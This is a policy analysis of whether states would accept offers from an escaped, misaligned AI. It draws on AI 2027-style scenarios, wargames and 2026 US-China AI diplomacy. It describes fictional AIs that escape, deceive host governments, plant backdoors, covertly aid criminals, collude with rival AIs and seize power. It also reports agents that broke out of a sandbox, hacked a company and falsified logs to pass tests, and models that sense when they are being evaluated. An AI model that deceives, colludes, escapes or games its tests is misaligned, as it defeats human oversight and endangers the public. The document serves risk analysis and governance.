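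Agent-4 uses most of this message to influence estimates of three variables from the earlier models: how bad American domination would be (L), how likely it is (r), and how likely somebody else is to accept (s). It tries to lower the estimated chance of betrayal (p) mainly by mentioning the off switch and claiming to care about all of humanity.

In response, the United States threatens any government that runs Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. Governments that turn Agent-4 away can share 15 per cent of America's AI compute and use a powerful version of Elara-3, provided they let American auditors search their large data centres. The United States opens its own data centres to inspection in return. Its closest allies also get votes on a few of the biggest decisions about AI.

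Those allies accept quickly, as do several other countries. They start by giving Agent-4 only low-stakes tasks. More than a dozen countries refuse, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They object that borrowed American compute would leave them as dependent as before. The offer does not guarantee them access to later models.

This caution doesn't last. Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, then helps its hosts' police catch them. As war starts to look likely, many governments let it choose targets for their drones and cruise missiles. It hides backdoors in the military software of governments that don't.

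On 4 December Iranian drones strike an American AI company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon. So they contact Elara-3 and offer to leave the Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 takes the proposal to the White House, which accepts it.

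Governments then sign a public arms-control treaty and shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute for several months. The three AIs together design a fourth, Consensus-1, which enforces both the treaty and the secret division of space, which the host governments never learn about. In later decades Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes, which realise too late that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have betrayed them.

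Agent-4 used its sponsors to gain bargaining power, which let it make a deal with the country that had tried to delete it. A host that worries only about being attacked by its AI overlooks the possibility that the AI could betray it by making peace with its enemy.

### What the result depends on

The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody can retrain Agent-4, so Agent-4 can give its weights away without weakening its position. If a host's engineers could make their copy obedient, every government could use the leaked weights without giving Agent-4 anything in return, and Agent-4 would have nothing left to offer. Anthropic has retrained Claude not to blackmail people, which suggests that today's models are easier to change, although they are also much weaker than Agent-4.

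Whether governments in the story accept the offer also depends on whether they have another model to use. Washington gives up Agent-4 when it has Elara-3, and Beijing does the same when it has Deep-2. The governments that accept have nothing comparable. In 2026 most of them could have downloaded a free model a few months behind the best, but AI improves so fast in the story that six months is an enormous gap.

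India's decision is harder to believe, because it would invite sanctions from the country whose servers India most depends on. The scenario doesn't explain how India would replace what it lost.

The scenario also depends heavily on persuasion. Agent-4 and Deep-2 spread their version of events through tens of thousands of disguised online accounts, and Deep-2 is already a trusted adviser in Beijing. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that persuasion plays a larger part here than in its earlier work. It also made the American government somewhat more competent and alignment slightly easier. Without Elara-3, which turns out to be trustworthy, the White House would have had no safe model to offer other countries and no reliable negotiator.

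Kokotajlo, who leads the group, said the upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or a third world war might have broken out. The scenario's main author couldn't say whether the treaty was more likely to hold or collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

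### The two endings of AI 2027

The story is a variation on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In that scenario too, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them while China is only about two months behind, and the plot then splits into two branches.

In one ending, a committee of company leaders and government officials fears that a pause would give China the lead, so it keeps Agent-4 running with some quick fixes. The warning signs go away. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the government gives it more and more authority, and AIs eventually kill nearly everyone. This is a clear example of the empowering case, because no AI escapes. China affects the decision mainly by giving the committee a reason to hurry.

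In the other ending, the committee slows down, shuts off Agent-4 and builds safer models. The committee has the same evidence in both endings, so they don't show which decision is more likely, only that Kokotajlo and his co-authors found both believable. Kokotajlo has since admitted that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown without resisting was a flaw, which is partly why the later scenario exists.

The White House has an easier decision in the later scenario. An AI has already caused the deaths of four hospital patients by removing a safety check from drug-dispensing software, so the public is angry and officials are more willing to believe the worst. Another American company also has a strong model, Elara-3, which the White House allows to keep running. Shutting down Agent-4 is still a sacrifice, but a smaller one than it would be for a government with no other model.

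### A breakout that brings rivals together

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) starts from the same story, but rogue AIs begin spreading in mid-2026, after somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. By November, about 100,000 copies are running without human oversight. About 70 per cent of them are trying to earn money, 20 per cent are fighting cyberwars for governments, 7 per cent have miscellaneous goals, and 3 per cent aim to cause destruction. No wave of this size is known to have happened, so Ånestrand's dates look too early, but the same events could still follow if the spread began later.

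In one scenario, China steals Agent-2, an older OpenBrain model, in February 2027. Both superpowers then send AI agents to attack each other's networks with little supervision. Within about a month, cloud companies and hackers have obtained Agent-2's weights and are selling access to them, and there are about a million rogue AIs. Terrorists use some of these AIs to work on a bioweapon. In August, either the terrorists or careless research causes an engineered pandemic.

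Agent-4 breaks out of OpenBrain in October. The United States and China respond by jointly developing an aligned superintelligence and chips that rogue AIs can't use. Agent-4's successor has fewer resources than the two countries but could still destroy them along with itself, so it settles for some territory in space.

The two stories differ most in what governments know when the AI escapes. In the AI Futures Project's version, the main evidence against Agent-4 is an ambiguous test run by the United States, which would benefit if other countries believed the result. In Ånestrand's version, rogue AIs have been causing trouble for more than a year, so Chinese officials don't have to rely on American claims. Each government can also see that the others have suffered. That raises p and lowers s, and both changes make refusal easier in the two-state model.

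The escaped AIs also behave differently. The first Agent-4 courts governments one at a time and hides its part in the crimes it encourages. In Ånestrand's story, the AI copies itself rapidly and starts building a successor, which makes it look like an enemy to every government. An AI that understood geopolitical rivalry would probably prefer the first approach, so the cooperation in Ånestrand's story depends partly on the AI making a mistake.

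The governments in Ånestrand's scenario aren't especially careful, either. Many outlaw paying or helping rogue AIs, but some welcome them as extra workers. The United States and China begin to cooperate only after they have spent months using autonomous AIs against each other and lost control of some.

Both stories end with a settlement, an AI called Consensus-1, and a share of space for the rogue AI. The resemblance is weak evidence that events would go this way, since Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027* in both cases.

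### RAND's Robot Insurgency

An exercise at least leaves the decisions to people who didn't write the story. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players spent about two hours acting as the American president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The fourth group was all officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

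The players first heard about a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories for unknown reasons.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would stop China from moving against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

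In all four runs, players considered international cooperation, including with China, vital against a rogue AI, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. This is closer to Ånestrand's story than to the other one. But the organisers had told the players that an AI was definitely to blame, whereas a real government might spend weeks suspecting Beijing. Nobody played China, so the runs can't show how China would have responded. The AI never communicated with anyone, so no government had an offer to consider.

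The players also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this, while hoping for help from a country they thought might attack them.

A rogue AI would be harder for the players to deal with if it had a state sponsor, because they would face a hostile state as well. The United States would want to punish the sponsor but would also need it to turn off the power. The players thought some measures made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and disabling dangerous robots. Their ideas for attacking the AI itself went as far as electromagnetic pulse weapons, which Vermeer has since judged unreliable.

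### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on many more games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. They ran Intelligence Rising 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, for almost 200 hours in total. Usually 8 to 12 people split into four teams, playing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

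In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policies and decides what AI research to do. It commits to these choices before it knows what the other teams have chosen, and it can keep some of them secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the two blocs raced. Stealing model weights or research secrets was one of the most common moves. In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and at least one of them usually broke the agreement in secret. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost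 every game.

These players were more worried about AI than most people. At least 39 of the 43 groups included someone working or training in AI development or governance. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. If even these players wouldn't wait, a government that had heard less about the danger might not either.

But teams also win by deploying the AI, and a bad dice roll does no real harm. After four or five hours of play, some teams may have deployed it just to see what would happen. Other groups paused development before anybody reached the most advanced AI, and their games often ended better.

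The race is also partly built into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early, and they made AI improve faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. Their findings come from the memories of three facilitators, who had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 games. They also give few counts. For example, they report "quite a few" attacks by the losing side but not how many games had one.

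The players who represented China tended to make it cautious. It was at least as careful about safety as the United States and more consistent, because American policy could change after an election. These games are better evidence of what Western people interested in AI imagine China would do than of what it would actually do. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. 21 of the games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and 8 online, and none of the recorded locations was in China.

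### When only one side is cautious

Kokotajlo's group also runs tabletop games, and these have somebody playing the AIs. A participant has published a short account of two of them.

In the first exercise, the organisers made the American government unusually competent and unusually worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. China was willing to accept nearly any deal that gave it a share of the future, because the United States could otherwise have carried on and probably won the race. China made a counterproposal, but even Brazil wouldn't support it, because it was afraid to oppose the United States. In the group's written scenario, Brazil defies the United States and runs Agent-4. This may be because Agent-4 had offered Brazil something, or because two people had different ideas about how Brazil would behave.

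In the second game, China was the competent and worried player. It considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable, while the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to. This time the AIs won easily. China was ahead on safety and did all it could to catch up in compute, but it had nothing to offer an American side that was winning and didn't care about the danger. The game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on.

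China therefore gained little from being well informed when its stronger rival was not. This matches Karnofsky's point that reassurance achieves nothing with people who don't believe in the risk. However, the organisers had decided in advance which government would be cautious, so it is unsurprising that the American side wanted a pause in only one of the two games.

The AIs won without having to escape to a sponsor. Once they were persuasive enough, everybody important needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs turned every human disagreement to their advantage. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided. The participant wasn't sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If they are, a government could empower a misaligned AI just by taking its advice.

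### The offer itself

None of these exercises put the offer directly to a player. RAND's AI was silent, Intelligence Rising has no team playing an AI, and the AIs in the cautious-China game worked through advisers. Kokotajlo says great upheavals followed by a treaty happen quite often in his group's games, but he doesn't give a number or describe what any AI offered to whom.

Such an exercise would be hard to make realistic, because an AI's strongest argument might be several years of excellent service. In an afternoon, the person playing the AI can only say that it has behaved well. The people playing the host's officials don't have time to get used to relying on it, and their careers don't depend on data centres already built for it.

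The players also have nothing to lose. A real leader might gamble on an AI because the alternative was prison or death, or refuse because his children would have to live with the result. A player could accept the offer out of curiosity, since extinction in a game has no real consequences, or refuse it because accepting would look foolish in a room full of people who worry about AI. Exercises could therefore overstate or understate how willing real leaders would be to accept, and nobody has measured either error.

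## How have governments weighed advantage against AI safety so far?

Real governments have faced smaller decisions than those in the scenarios. In 2026 the United States and China had to decide how fast to give AI to their armed forces, and what to tell each other if an AI got out of control. These decisions are indirect evidence of how a government would respond to an AI's offer, because neither involved sheltering an AI that another country wanted shut down.

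### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), sent his senior commanders and officials a strategy for building an "AI-first" force. The strategy treats military AI as a race that the faster side will win (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

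In that sentence, Hegseth weighed the danger from a rival (rL) against the danger from the AI (pD) without estimating either. Like the German Admiralty in 1917, he relied on how bad the alternative looked.

He also didn't define alignment. If he meant it in the usual sense, he was telling his staff to put up with some misalignment. But the strategy also includes a complaint about "ideological 'tuning'", so he may have been thinking partly of political bias. The public text doesn't discuss losing control of an AI, though the classified annexes it refers to might.

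The orders around that sentence are better evidence of how much risk Hegseth would take. Suppliers must let the department deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and this will be a primary criterion when it buys AI. Officials must weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute, and Hegseth wants obstacles removed in several areas, including testing and certification. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, even if the company's own usage policy would forbid it.

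Thirty days is a short time to get to know a model. Frequent updates also mean the department will keep receiving unfamiliar models, and the next one may be far more capable than the last, as happened at Zero Energy.

Hegseth's strategy leaves some protections in place. The board can't waive laws, and the department is supposed to build its systems so that it can replace any component quickly. If one company's model misbehaved, the department could switch to a competitor's.

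The armed forces have taken up AI quickly. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy has adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy. GenAI.mil, the department's main platform for generative AI, had 80,000 daily users when it launched in December 2025 and 1.5 million by June 2026, about half of the three million people Hegseth wanted to reach. Some use it for military planning and combat operations, and others for routine office work. The office work carries little risk, but the department would find it hard to turn off a system that 1.5 million people use every day.

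### When trust becomes the limit

*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States should move urgently but argues that alignment will matter more as models improve. Until recently, the armed forces couldn't give an AI much responsibility because it wasn't clever enough. Once it is, how much responsibility they can give it will depend on whether they can trust it.

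CNAS explains why the next version of an AI system may not fix misalignment, although the word "imperfect" makes it sound like an ordinary defect. In 1991 a timing error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. Engineers can trace an error like that through the software's rules and correct it, but a modern AI model learns its behaviour from data, so there are no such rules to trace. If a targeting system has learned to aim at the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at finding them.

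Testing helps less than it used to. On some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A government can also make things worse by refusing to buy models whose written reasoning reveals bad intentions, because this gives developers an incentive to train models that don't write them down.

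CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely to appear in war than in office work. Fighting creates situations that nobody trained the model for, and the enemy will try to confuse it. Developers mostly teach their models to be honest and harmless, while an army needs one that keeps secrets and deceives the enemy without also deceiving its own side.

The paper also describes how a government could empower an AI without ever deciding to. An AI that analyses intelligence is more valuable if it can see more secrets, one that plans operations is more useful when connected to command systems, and one that hacks works best with direct internet access. Each improvement in ability therefore gives officials a reason to remove another restriction, and CNAS thinks this pressure is already growing.

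An AI company can slow down a government that wants fewer restrictions by refusing to remove them. CNAS attributes a confrontation between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 partly to disagreement about how to handle reliability and alignment in military use. But Hegseth's rule on "any lawful use" would remove many of a company's grounds for refusing.

This is fairly good evidence for the empowering case. A large military has said in writing that it will tolerate some misalignment to stay ahead, and has changed how it buys and tests AI accordingly. But this is poor evidence for sheltering. The department was buying products from American companies that it can sue, regulate or replace, and none of those products had openly escaped from its maker. An official who trusts an AI because an American company built it might therefore refuse one that had escaped from a Chinese company.

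China's armed forces appear to want similar things. According to CNAS, Beijing sees AI as a chance to upset American military superiority, and the People's Liberation Army has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military hopes to win by making decisions faster than its opponents. These are judgments by analysts in Washington, so they are weaker evidence of Chinese policy than Hegseth's signed orders are of American policy.

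### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The models found a flaw in the sandbox, got out and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public collection of AI models and data, to find information that would help them pass OpenAI's tests. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

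The agents in the Hugging Face attack were rogue for a while, and the attack makes it easier to believe that an AI could get out of a test environment and reach the outside world. It provides very little evidence about whether a state would accept a deal, because the agents were trying to do well in a test and weren't looking for a sponsor. A government that wanted to exploit the attack would have needed the models themselves, and the break-in didn't give any government OpenAI's weights.

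Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models. This meant submitting real malicious code and commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an analysis for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Sherman (2026) takes this as a warning against treating AI as a contest in which anything good for China is bad for the United States. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that they compete with American ones. But a ban would have left an American company without the tool that helped it fight off another American company's agents. He wants policymakers to compare how models perform in practice before restricting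 them by country of origin.

He is right about that case, though it shows less about how governments treat each other. Z.ai had already released the model, so nobody in Beijing had to decide whether to help. The case does show that an organisation under attack will use a tool it has some reason to distrust if the trusted ones fail. Governments might do the same in an emergency, but Hugging Face took a far smaller risk than a government would, because GLM 5.2 was a known product and the company didn't have to give anything in return for using it.

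An official who already wanted fewer restraints on AI could also use this incident to argue for giving the government's own AI more power, even though it ought to make the government more cautious. The attackers had no usage policy to obey, while the defenders' models refused to help, so the official could reasonably ask for unrestricted models to protect the country's networks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the Trump administration's dealings with China, has similarly cited danger as a reason for speed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers were using in cyber-attacks, was for American companies to keep their lead. Other American politicians want to slow down. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member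 of Congress, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay on the loss of human control by Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer.

### Trump and Xi on slowing down

President Trump has been fairly open about not wanting to slow down on AI. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, he wrote that "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the simplest form of the argument from relative gains.

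At the White House, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". When he met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to the official account relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

This sounds more cautious than Trump, but it also suits China. A government that is behind has an interest in agreed limits, provided that they apply to the country that is ahead. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary from the state-run site China Economic Net, republished by Qianlong, says that AI must remain under human control and serve people, and it praises the new dialogue with Washington. It also criticises barriers to trade in technology, which would include American limits on selling chips to China.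 An American official could dismiss the safety argument as a request for chips, much as a Chinese official might dismiss an American warning about a fugitive AI.

Sincere or not, statements like these are poor guides to what a leader would do in a crisis. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but also said people had to watch the technology and be careful. That same week, Fox News reported that he had said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. His remarks from those few days could support a prediction that he would accept an AI's offer or that he would refuse it.

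### A channel for AI incidents

The two governments nevertheless decided on a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so it can't have been the original reason for the talks. In September, after the Washington summit, they announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

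*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official announcements of their dialogue on AI. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. The wording is otherwise almost identical.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let either side alert the other directly. But a week later nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed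 out.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident, and the experts VOA interviewed had different views. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The attack on Hugging Face would meet that test. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI accidentally shutting down a hospital. By that standard, the attack on Hugging Face might not count, and an AI that escaped but did no harm almost certainly wouldn't.

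Neither threshold would clearly cover the breach in Australia, because Australia is not a party to the arrangement. Middle powers are among the more plausible hosts for a fugitive AI, but they would get no warning through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

Even so, the channel could be useful if an AI escaped. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted a private line to Beijing before a crisis began, and two governments that have never discussed such an incident would waste time working out whom to call. But a distrustful rival may not believe a warning sent through the channel.

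Triolo noted that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. He also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which a convincing warning might have to include.

Some supporters of the talks hope to gain an advantage from them. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks for what they could reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. This makes the talks easier to defend in Washington but gives Beijing a reason to say less. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

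### What the November meeting produced

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but news coverage up to 5 December describes no separate session of the new dialogue. Bessent announced the main result on American television on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

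No written statement from the talks includes the commitment to human control of military AI that Bessent described. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no military limits, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent was also inconsistent, first describing the commitment as covering any military decision and then only major actions. He didn't explain whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation at the start. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

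The idea has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more and would be much harder to define. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, while an army that uses AI makes thousands of small decisions, many of them about what information to show the people in charge.

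Liao welcomed the understanding but worried about how it would work in a war. He said that unless governments spell out which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. An officer could satisfy the Shenzhen understanding by approving every strike, even if the AI chose the targets and summarised the intelligence.

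The understanding wouldn't prevent a government from sheltering an AI, because it covers only who gives military orders. The AI would mostly be offering capabilities that the government could gain before anyone gave an order. The government could give a fugitive AI a data centre, ask it for stolen secrets and weapons designs, and still have an officer sign every military order.

Competition continued through the same week. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that competing over AI did not conflict with agreeing to keep people involved in military decisions, and he may be right about that narrow promise. But the chip rules would leave China with less computing power to give a fugitive AI that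 offered its help, and with more reason to want that help.

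## What would make states more likely to refuse?

A government is more likely to refuse an AI's offer if it is less afraid of its rival, has less to gain from the deal, expects other governments to refuse, or believes that the AI is dangerous. Most proposals would change one of these. But few were designed with a fugitive AI in mind, so a plan that would serve its original purpose well may do little to make a government refuse.

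### Limits that a rival can check

A government has less reason to take a dangerous AI as insurance if it can see that its rival isn't building a much stronger one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would let governments see this, though its main aim is to prevent human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

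Members would ban any training run of more than 10^24 computer operations, and inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24. Some companies have already exceeded the upper limit, including China's DeepSeek, whose R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full efficiency they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so anyone cheating with one small hidden cluster would progress slowly.

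Limits on computing don't stop people from finding ways to train models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued for four years, a legal training run could produce a model that would take 81 times as much computing today. They therefore want to ban research that makes training more efficient, and to enforce the ban through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

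Kokotajlo would rather slow AI down than stop it for decades. In July 2026, he and his colleagues released the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario they recommend but don't predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments pause AI development, let companies resume at an agreed pace, and pause again in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The governments allow superintelligence in 2040. Companies publish their research methods throughout, so neither country can get far ahead in secret.

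Kokotajlo's group doubts that any such deal would last for ever, since the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after about thirty years. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its chips abroad to keep its rival from seizing them, so neither would start the next race with far more compute than before.

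Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the two governments would check on each other. They would post auditors at the few firms that design or make advanced AI chips, and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' heavy electricity use, then move nearly all the chips to sites that both could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5 per cent of the chips.

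Some of the methods exist already:

| Method | What it can show | Ready now? | Would it expose a sheltered AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Yes | No |
| Factory and sales records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | Yes, if the host lets them in | No |
| Chips that report their location | Whether chips have moved | Not securely | No |
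| Devices that monitor a data centre's work | Whether it is training a model or running one | In one to a few years | Only if they also identify the model |

All of these track the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing, and that large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but only in countries that let them in.

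Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The expense would be modest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, put it at several billion dollars for the first equipment, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

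But nearly all of this is designed to catch countries *training* a new AI, and a fugitive AI is already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that once an AI is dangerous merely to run, governments have to control running as well as training. On Karnofsky's figures, the 16 chips that anyone could keep at home would run about 160 copies. A country that cheated could run far more. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China, with a year to prepare, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group thinks a secret project of about that size would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A fugitive AI wouldn't need that decade, because it would already be trained, and 100,000 hidden chips could run about a million copies of it.

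Scattered computers present the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the largest successful training run on scattered chips reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Running copies of a finished model on scattered chips is much easier, because the copies don't have to exchange data constantly.

Verified limits would therefore do more to calm a government's fear of its rival than to reveal that the rival had taken in an AI. They would be even less likely to reveal that the rival had empowered one. Inspectors could detect that only by checking which models a data centre was running and what those models could control, and armed forces would probably resist such checks more than anything else in the treaty.

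Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that good inspections wouldn't settle the real dispute, which is over relative power. Plan A attracts China by letting it catch up, and Washington would probably reject it for that reason. If the plan instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. The AI Futures Project answers that anyone worried about losing control of AI should prefer the plan to the present race, as should most people worried about a few companies or officials gaining too much power. This is a good answer for leaders who already have those worries, but President Trump's remarks about preserving American leadership suggest he would need more persuading.

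*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries could cripple each other's economies but would have no agreed procedure for settling disputes. Kokotajlo imagines an arrangement less like a treaty than like the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact. Such contact might resolve small disagreements, but the wartime allies had a common enemy whose existence neither doubted.

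Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Scher and colleagues say the political will for their own treaty doesn't yet exist. Barnett and Scher propose a more modest step, an "Off Switch" consisting of the laws, inspections and chip records that governments would need to halt AI development if they later decided to. A government that doubted the danger could support this without agreeing to a halt.

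### Something better than the AI's offer

A government gains less from a fugitive AI if it can already get good AI from its allies. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that would offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, use of the best AIs and a share of the wealth.

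How much this would help depends on why a government is tempted. In the first example of the one-government model, matching the AI's entire offer would halve the highest chance of betrayal that the government would tolerate, from about 2 per cent to 1. If a government instead put the chance of domination at 90 per cent and thought domination would be half as bad as destruction, matching the offer would lower that limit only from 46 per cent to 45, so a government this afraid of domination would need protection more than technology.

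Promises of protection have a mixed record. South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s partly because it depended on its alliance with the United States. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Officials who remember Ukraine might trust an AI on their own soil more than another state's written promise.

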